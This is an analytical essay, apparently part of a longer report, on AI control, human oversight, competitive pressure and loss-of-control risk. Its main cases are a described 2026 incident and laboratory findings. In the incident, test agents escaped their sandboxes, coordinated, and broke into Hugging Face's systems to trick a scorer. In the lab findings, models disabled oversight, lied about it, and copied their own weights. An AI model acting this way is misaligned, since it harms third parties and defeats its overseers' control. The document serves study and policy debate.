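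Monitoring needs a person only when an alarm goes off, and a circuit breaker needs no person at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. They think companies will mostly want this control anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on their prediction that AI systems won't be much more capable than people who use AI. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. This is slight evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people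 often give to charity voluntarily.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, agrees that control is an important part of safety and says such methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. But it considers them most suitable for an early period, when systems are close to human ability, and sees them mainly as a way to gain time. A reader made a similar objection to Lee, that a sandbox holds only a system that can't hack its way out. Lee replied that some people put more faith in intelligence than he does, relative to knowledge, relationships and physical resources.

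### Delegating to people and delegating to AI

Economists call the difficulty Lee describes the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may have different interests. When the subject is AI, "delegate" is less confusing than "agent."

Shareholders can't follow a manager around all day, a patient under anaesthetic can't watch the surgeon, and voters never read most of what officials sign. Many of them couldn't judge each step even if they saw it. Instead, shareholders pay managers partly in shares, hire auditors and can replace the board. A patient can get a second opinion before the operation and sue after it, and the surgeon could lose their licence. Voters rely on courts, journalists and rival parties to expose misconduct, and can remove a government at the next election. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate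 Humanity?* that delegating to AI doesn't by itself disempower people who can still make the final decisions and replace the system.

Much of this works by deterrence, so even occasional checks can be effective. Suppose a surgeon could earn £10,000 from an unnecessary operation but would lose a career worth £2 million if anyone found out. Even if the surgeon cared only about money, a chance of discovery above 0.5% would keep them honest. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches about one fault in eight, would therefore deter such a surgeon.

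An AI agent has no career to lose, and deleting a copy that misbehaved doesn't change how the next copy behaves. The nearest equivalent to punishment is training a model not to repeat the misbehavior developers catch, but the model may learn to avoid getting caught instead. Checks on AI systems therefore have to prevent harm directly rather than deter it, so a one-in-eight chance of catching a fault is much less reassuring than it would be with people.

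People also share interests and habits that no contract mentions. Even a dishonest manager usually wants to stay out of prison and live in a society that works. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* points out that people hardly notice most of their norms until someone breaks them. Its example is an AI system that hacks an airline when asked to book a sold-out flight. Training can teach a model many such norms, but it's hard to know whether the model will follow them in an unfamiliar situation.

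Reputation and liability give the companies that build and use AI a reason to restrict their agents, even though neither applies to the systems themselves. In a reply to readers, Lee says lawyers learned to be more careful after some got into trouble for filing AI-written documents without checking them. A reader objected that many fields lack the institutions that law and medicine have for punishing such mistakes.

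People can also use one model as a rival expert to check another, though different models may make the same mistakes. The difference in speed between people and AI is harder to overcome. An annual audit can catch a manager partway through a slow fraud, but an agent that takes ten actions a second will take about 315 million between audits. Lee accepts that armed forces will let machines make some split-second decisions, but he expects generals to keep the slower ones, such as how many drones to send and what kinds of targets to attack.

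In other ways, AI systems are easier to manage than people. A company can test a model on the same task 10,000 times, record everything it writes, and go back to an earlier version, none of which is possible with a surgeon.

Even among people, restrictions aren't always enough. The AI Futures Project points out that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. Ordinary security assumes that an organisation knows who its friends are and that its enemies will spend a limited amount on attacking it. Neither assumption would hold for a very capable AI system working against its owner. The comparison with human delegation therefore supports Lee's claim that people can delegate without watching every step, but it doesn't show that restrictions can replace trustworthiness.

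### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. The table lists the main dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

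| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run gets unintended access to the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such access and messages between agents |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, but agents again exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
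| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI also reported that agents accessed four accounts on four other services. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research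 clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

The agents did all this to pass a test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR believes that some were impossible. It concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that agents could trick it. Most agents already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

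Several other incidents in 2026 involved Anthropic's models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also mentions incidents that year, which OpenAI described as separate, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of its kind.

### Whether the restrictions failed or were badly set up

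One reading of the incident is that restrictions failed against a capable system. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Its security team then fixed the problems it had found, and the agents got back on the internet the day the rebuilt service started running. The separation between copies, which Lee considers an advantage of AI agents, also failed. In *Planned Obsolescence*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

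This reading is more worrying because, according to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 86%. If agents can communicate, one agent's success may let all of them out.

The other reading is that OpenAI set up its restrictions badly and can repair them. It hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

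People also had time to act. The attack began 46 days after the first unintended internet access, and an OpenAI team had noticed the problem in May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't realise its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Staff at Knight Capital also missed early warnings. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that an organisation remains accountable for what its agents do and should design containment assuming that other safeguards may fail.

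OpenAI has since paused some training and started isolating risky work more strictly, so that a single breach doesn't give access to the internet. When staff get one of the most severe alerts, they have to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over three days, there would have been about 120 every half hour. The rule would therefore limit an attack but not prevent it. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

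Most of the evidence that these repairs will work comes from OpenAI, which improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, says in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was outside their remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether developers' repairs address the underlying causes. Such an investigation could take months. Human limits also constrained the investigators, who had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

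Both readings seem partly right. Poor preparation explains why the incident went on for so long, but better preparation wouldn't guarantee that a sandbox has no unknown flaws. The incident was unusual because few companies ask AI agents to practise hacking with some safeguards turned off. But most companies have less expertise than OpenAI, and the models they use will probably keep getting better at finding flaws.

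The incident also shows a limit to Lee's comparison with management, because Hugging Face wasn't managing these agents. It could strengthen its own defences, but OpenAI set the agents' permissions. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. An organisation can restrict its own agents but depends on others to restrict theirs. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

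### What an agent needs to finish a job

Restrictions also make agents less useful. Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix the problem. The table shows permissions that the owner could add one at a time.

| Added permission | What it lets the agent do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a copy of the code and test it on invented orders | Propose a fix | The owner loses some time |
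| Install outside software | Test the fix with the shop's usual tools | Harmful software gets in, or the agent reaches other systems |
| Read real payment records | See what the affected orders have in common | Customers' data leaks |
| Change the live shop | Stop the double charges | The shop can't take payments |
| Issue refunds | Repay the customers | Money goes to the wrong people |

With only the first permission, the agent can do almost no harm, but it may not solve the problem. The shop might charge customers twice only when they pay from a foreign bank. If none of the invented orders includes such a payment, a fix could pass every test and still not work. A programmer could prepare real records with the names removed, but that takes time.

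Even the second permission carries some risk. OpenAI's sandboxes had access to a service for installing software because some tasks needed it, and that service was involved in the July incident.

The owner can make some of the other permissions safer by limiting them. If the shop owes 300 customers £40 each, or £12,000 in total, the owner could let the agent make refunds of up to £50 each and £15,000 overall, with the payment system enforcing both limits. The shop then can't lose more than £15,000 through refunds, however badly the agent behaves, but a person has to handle larger refunds, such as one for £900.

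Changes to the live shop are harder to limit in this way, because even a small one can stop all payments. The owner could require a programmer to approve each change. But if the agent finds the fault on a Saturday night, the shop will go on overcharging customers until the programmer sees the request. After a few weekends like that, the owner may decide to let the agent make changes without approval.

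## Why people may give up oversight they could keep

The owner of the online shop could have kept approving every change, but stopped because the delay cost money and annoyed customers. According to premise 4, many people will make this kind of choice, even with systems whose failures would do far more harm than a double charge. They may do so because competitors leave them little choice, or because the systems make better decisions than people do, so handing over control seems sensible even without a competitor.

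### The pressure from competitors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) describes the dilemma that Lee rejected. Once AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, competition may force companies, governments and armed forces to cut back on human checks. The systems then wouldn't need to scheme for influence, because people would give it to them. The paper states this in a few sentences without a formal model, but a small game shows what has to be true for it to hold.

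Suppose two firms use AI agents to run the same service, and their customers pay £100 million a year in total. Proper human review costs each firm £10 million a year. If only one firm drops review, it can work faster and charge less, so it takes £15 million of its rival's revenue. A firm without review has a 10% chance each year of a serious accident, which would cost each firm £80 million because frightened customers would leave both. A firm that drops review therefore adds £8 million a year to each firm's expected losses.

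The table shows one firm's expected yearly profit, ignoring all other costs.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | £40 million | £17 million |
| Firm cuts review | £57 million | £34 million |

A firm earns £17 million more by cutting review, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore cut it and earn £34 million each, although they would have earned £40 million each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is reckless or misinformed.

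Liability can change the result. Suppose an accident also does £300 million of damage to people outside the industry. If courts make the firm pay for that damage, cutting review costs it another £30 million a year on average, and both firms do better by keeping review. Any payment above £170 million per accident would be enough. But if a firm can pay only £150 million before it goes bankrupt, the expected cost is £15 million a year and it still cuts review. Liability is therefore least effective against the largest disasters, which proponents of the argument worry about most.

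A common rule can also work. If inspectors catch half of the firms that drop review, a fine above £34 million removes the incentive to do so. Each firm would earn £6 million a year more if both obeyed such a rule, so both have a selfish reason to ask for one. But if the rule covers only one of them, that firm earns £17 million while its rival earns £57 million. Bengio and colleagues recommend both remedies. They want developers and owners to be legally responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and standards that apply to every company.

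Neither remedy is easy to apply between states, because they have no common court with the power to fine them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a government may think it irresponsible not to adopt a superior military system. It suggests that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping human control over their weapons. Even a government that distrusts the enemy's officers may prefer them to a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion.

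The game's result depends on its numbers, which are invented. If customers moved more than £2 million of revenue to the firm that kept review because they preferred it, neither firm would cut review. Catalini and colleagues expect something like this in the long run, with the most successful companies treating verification as part of production and building a reputation for reliability. They also warn that high output can hide the risks a company is accumulating. Customers can reward careful review only if they can tell which firm does it.

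Cheaper safeguards, such as the restrictions Lee recommends in Understanding AI, would also change the result. Suppose a sandbox prevents accidents as well as human review does, but costs a firm only £2 million a year, plus £3 million of revenue lost to a rival without one. Dropping it would leave the firm £3 million a year worse off. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 3, because competition gives firms little reason to abandon safeguards that are cheap and work well.

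### Handing decisions to better decision-makers

People may also hand over decisions when nobody is competing with them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) starts from the idea that driving a car yourself may soon be a disadvantage and therefore rare. It then extends this to every use of human judgement:

1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
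2. People give them most decisions, at least where competence matters.
3. The systems can often also take decisions that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The systems' advantage could be that they think better, cost less or work faster. This argument requires only that people choose the best decision-maker available, and doesn't depend on an accident or a price war.

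The main counterargument on the same page is that owning far superior software doesn't usually disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. This is an objection to step 4. For example, a driver who uses satellite navigation lets a program choose every turn, but still reaches the address they typed in, probably sooner, and so has gained some control in the wider sense.

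But the driver can also see whether they have arrived at the right house. The page quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company without any adult they can trust. The child has to hire someone to run it, and a dishonest candidate may interview as well as an honest one. Owning the company doesn't help the child choose. The counterargument is therefore strong for software whose results the owner can judge, and weaker for advice that takes years to prove right or wrong.

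Step 2 also overstates how much competence determines who makes decisions. Countries hold elections and use juries even though a panel of experts might decide some questions better, because people care about who decides as well as about the result. It is harder to say how long people will keep caring about who decides if AI becomes far more competent than they are.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of passive loss of control. They too expect competition to put companies that keep strict oversight at a significant disadvantage, but their main claim is about why economies and governments serve people at all.

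People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need them. About 60% of the United States' GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy needs people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is much of the reason institutions remain useful to people, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

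If AI systems do most of the work, institutions no longer depend on people in this way. The nearest existing example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue rather than taxes and so can give less attention to its citizens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each one might do exactly what its owner asked, while the institutions as a whole gradually do less of what people want.

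Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, they may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies would also have money to lobby against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of disempowerment. In the milder form, people may become richer while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

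### Who would still have power

The main criticism is that this process would leave some people very powerful. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, agrees that people may stop earning wages. But he argues that some people will still own companies and other assets, and AI systems can invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages and give the money to people. He expects economic power to stay with humans but become concentrated among far fewer of them.

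Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost their own power. They would have AI advisers far more intelligent than any person, and those advisers, if honest, would warn them of the danger. He adds that these leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

In the two-firm game, a firm that cuts review gains £17 million in the first year. If its rival then cuts review too, the firm earns £34 million a year instead of the £40 million it would have earned had both kept it. Three such years cost it £18 million, more than it gained. Two patient firms might therefore keep review without any law, provided each can see what the other is doing. This gets harder with hundreds of firms. When Davidson tries to construct the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, he imagines a world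 with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular markets, where many customers prefer systems that flatter them.

In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the website LessWrong, a critic compared the owners of AI-run companies to today's shareholders, who may have little idea what their companies do but still benefit from them. A co-author of the paper replied that AI rights were probably the most important issue, and that protections for these owners would start to break down there first. If the law let AI systems own property, the money these companies make would no longer have to go to people.

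*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises another difficulty for the shareholders by arguing that property rights support trade only while an AI gains more from trading with people than from breaking the rules. It argues that these gains disappear once the AI no longer needs people, though it accepts that laws would protect people if they still bound the AI after that point. But an AI that would seize its owners' property as soon as it could is misaligned, so this argument partly supports Davidson. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misalignment or end with power concentrated among people.

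Davidson's criticism hardly affects premise 4. He expects that people will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI. But he denies that everyone would then lose control. If a small elite still directed the systems, this wouldn't count as loss of control in the sense used here, which requires that the systems be outside anyone's control. Most people might take little comfort in that, since, as Chin and colleagues point out, one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

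Other critics expect people to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes giving AI agents a corporate form, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but think it will matter less if politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks technologies also provoke opposition, political movements and conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the process, but he doesn't estimate how strong they would be. Conflict may not improve oversight, since governments that fear one another may hand more decisions to AI.

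### How much one developer has handed over

Anthropic publishes some of the clearest figures on delegation, all about its own work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

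Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate who led the work. It also sells Claude, so it benefits if readers believe Claude can do this much. The figures measure who does the work, not how well anyone checks it. A company could have an AI system write all its code and still have people read every line, and Anthropic says that people still supervise the work Claude leads. But if the figures are roughly right, the share of work Claude leads grew at least 26-fold in six months, and the company's capacity to supervise such work is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast.

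Companies also have reasons not to delegate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money. A later version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Competition would not force a shop to use such an agent, because the losses would appear in its accounts within weeks. The pressure to stop reviewing an agent's work is greatest when the agent usually does well and its rare failures take longer to appear.

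### Pledges and pauses

Bengio and colleagues wanted AI companies to make "if-then" commitments until regulation was ready. Each company would specify the safety measures it would take if its models reached specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

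This is close to the reasoning in the two-firm game. A company well ahead of its rivals can pause without losing much, but one that is level with them loses customers, and its pause may not make the world much safer if the others carry on. The change is good evidence for premise 4 because Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety and had made the promise publicly.

Events the following summer are evidence in the other direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused the training of its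 latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the dilemma, in which no company ever slows down on its own, and they fit Jedlička's view that harm provokes a reaction. But they don't show that companies will act before something goes wrong. In the two-firm game, if an accident makes a firm raise its estimate of the yearly risk from 10% to 35%, its own expected loss from going without review rises from £8 million to £28 million. Cutting review would now leave it £3 million a year worse off, so even a selfish firm that had cut review would bring it back. This kind of correction works only if people can recover from the first accident.

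Some company leaders have also called for a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

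These statements are what the game predicts from firms that sincerely want to slow down, though a sceptic might call them publicity. Each firm gives up little by letting in evaluators and can do so without waiting for the others. It would give up much more by slowing down alone, so the firms ask for a common arrangement, which even one large company could undo by staying out.

### Legal duties to keep a human overseer

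Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a common rule of this kind for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that courts use in the administration of justice or that serve as safety components in regulated products. Their providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

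- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

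The EU has postponed these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover many AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues say that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends largely on intended use. A general coding agent could therefore fall outside Article 14. They also consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Its drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's responsibilities are clear, but an agent may change its plans and tools during a single job.

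Ben Green makes a more basic criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, so the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that official.

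The two-firm game shows how this could happen. Suppose the law requires a human reviewer but nobody checks whether the reviewer catches anything. Each firm could comply by spending £1 million a year on a few people who approve whatever the agents propose. The chance of an accident would stay at 10%, and each firm would earn £33 million, which is £1 million less than with no rule. People might also trust the service more than they should because it advertises human oversight.

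Green would require a government agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that there is evidence the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This would take time, and some useful systems would probably arrive late or not at all. These steps are also easier to demand of a government agency than of a private firm with competitors abroad.

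A defender of Article 14 can argue that the word "effectively", read strictly, forbids any high-risk system that people can't in fact oversee, rather than legitimising it. Regulators would then have to require evidence that oversight works, not just a named person and a stop button. For example, they could require companies to plant known faults in the work being reviewed, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and refuse to count reviewers who miss most of them as oversight.

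## Whether failed oversight leads to loss of control

A reviewer who misses every planted fault provides no oversight, but their employer may still come to no harm, because the system being reviewed may never do anything seriously wrong. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states that a lack of control is not harmful in itself, though it significantly raises the risk of various harms. To get from failed oversight to loss of control, the argument needs premise 5, that some systems act against human interests in ways that people cannot correct.

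### Capability, propensity and opportunity

In their discussion of active loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would allow it to happen:

- AI systems have capabilities that could let them undermine human control.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that do so.
- People deploy them where they have, or can get, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

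Suppose people deploy 10,000 systems without effective oversight. If 5% are capable enough, 2% have the propensity and 10% have the opportunity, and these properties are independent, the expected number that meet all three conditions is one. But the properties probably aren't independent, because people give the most important work to the systems that can do it. If every capable system also has the opportunity, the expected number is ten. These figures are invented, but they show why failed oversight alone doesn't determine whether people lose control, since the number would be zero if no system had the propensity.

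The capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control include deceiving overseers, carrying out long plans and continuing to run when people try to shut a system down. Laboratory studies have found some evidence of each. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) to a new server. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that such behaviour mostly failed in basic ways or got caught, and that causing a loss of control would require combining several of these abilities over a long period.

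They also judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Later evidence has weakened this finding. By May, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best agents reliably, and in July OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for about three days. They had got back onto the internet through a service that OpenAI had just rebuilt, which looks a lot like adapting to an obstacle. But METR doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, and hundreds of agents shared the attack. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the incident barely tested whether they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

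A system could have a harmful propensity because someone instructed it to undermine control, or because it is misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. An employee who gives a bad presentation is an example of incompetence, while stealing from the company is more like misalignment, because the employee succeeds at something the company didn't want. Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that would never misbehave in any situation from one that doesn't misbehave in the situations it actually encounters. The first is much harder to build, but people only need the second if they can predict or control which situations the system will encounter.

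An AI system's opportunity depends on how critical the systems around it are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. People decide most of this, so they can change this condition more directly than the others, although competitive pressure may prevent it.

None of this covers passive loss of control, such as gradual disempowerment, so showing that AI systems never seek power would answer only part of the argument.

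### Why many goals might lead to seeking power

Carlsmith's case for the active kind concerns systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or strategy. He argues that if such a system has a problematic objective, it will generally have a reason to seek and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system that wants more of nearly anything can get it more easily with money, computers and influence, and can't get it if someone switches the system off. "Want" and "seek" here describe what a system does, not what it feels.

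Not every misaligned system seeks power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A, though its designers meant it to supply town B too. That could do serious harm, but engineers can fix it. He is more concerned about a system that also resists their efforts to take it off the grid, or breaks into other computers to work out a better way of supplying town A.

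Carlsmith gives an example of machines learning that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and in one version the hiders locked away every ramp before the seekers could reach it. This shows that training can produce such behaviour without anyone rewarding it directly. But Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much planning was involved, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

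In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that problematic objectives might arise because people can't write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. He compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

Suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a week to divide between treating patients and cleaning, and the real value of its work is the hours of treatment multiplied by the hours of cleaning. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. The manager forgets about cleaning and tells a planning system to maximise treatment. If the system can move only ten hours from cleaning to treatment, the value falls to 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4%. If it can move all 50, the value falls to 100 × 0 = 0. A more capable system therefore does more damage by following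 the same bad instruction.

In a real clinic, the manager would notice the dirty wards and change the instruction. Russell worries that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent that change, since it can't maximise treatment if someone has given it a different goal. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. He proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. Such a system would have a reason to let people correct it, because it needs the information their corrections give about what they want.

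### Mistakes that people cannot undo

People made bridges and aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that failed. Carlsmith argues that this may not work with power-seeking systems, because a crashed plane does no further harm, whereas an escaped virus spreads and becomes harder to contain. An AI system that could copy itself would be more like the virus, and would also work against the people trying to stop it. He thinks this calls for far higher safety standards than we apply to bridges, and he is far from reassured by how people have handled dangerous laboratories and nuclear weapons.

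Delay matters a great deal when a system can copy itself, because the copies can multiply quickly. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes about a million in 20 hours. If people then delete 99.9% of them, about 1,000 remain, and ten hours later there are a million again. A large AI model probably couldn't keep this up, because each copy needs expensive computers, which are limited in number and fairly easy to find.

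*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its recovery plan on an AI system's dependence on infrastructure. A system operating across the world would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so people could contain it by cutting these off. But people need most of these things too. In the paper's most severe class of incident, they would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

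Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. If trading agents drive one another into a spiral that nobody intended, disconnecting them ends it, and automatic circuit breakers could do this quickly. A system that deliberately resists people might leave dormant copies behind and start again when people restore the network. People would therefore have to remove the threat before relaxing the emergency measures, and might have to take increasingly drastic steps. These steps would need human authorisation, and he acknowledges that some incidents could move faster than people can decide.

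On his account, whether people can regain control depends partly on their preparations. Hardware locks that open only with a secret code could hold even against a system far cleverer than its designers, because the locks rely on mathematical limits. Food reserves would make a long shutdown easier to survive. These measures are plausible, but nobody has tested them against a real loss of control.

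### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restrictions doesn't require anyone to approve every action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they also object to how people use the word "intelligence". They argue that the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people can alter the climate and ancient people couldn't, although their brains are much the same, because modern people have more knowledge and better tools. On this view, a clever system has little power unless people give it access, and people who use AI become more powerful too.

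This is a good reply to the simplest argument from intelligence, which is that people dominate chimpanzees because they are cleverer, so cleverer machines would dominate people. Carlsmith himself calls that argument suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. People can also shape the systems they build, an influence chimpanzees never had over human evolution.

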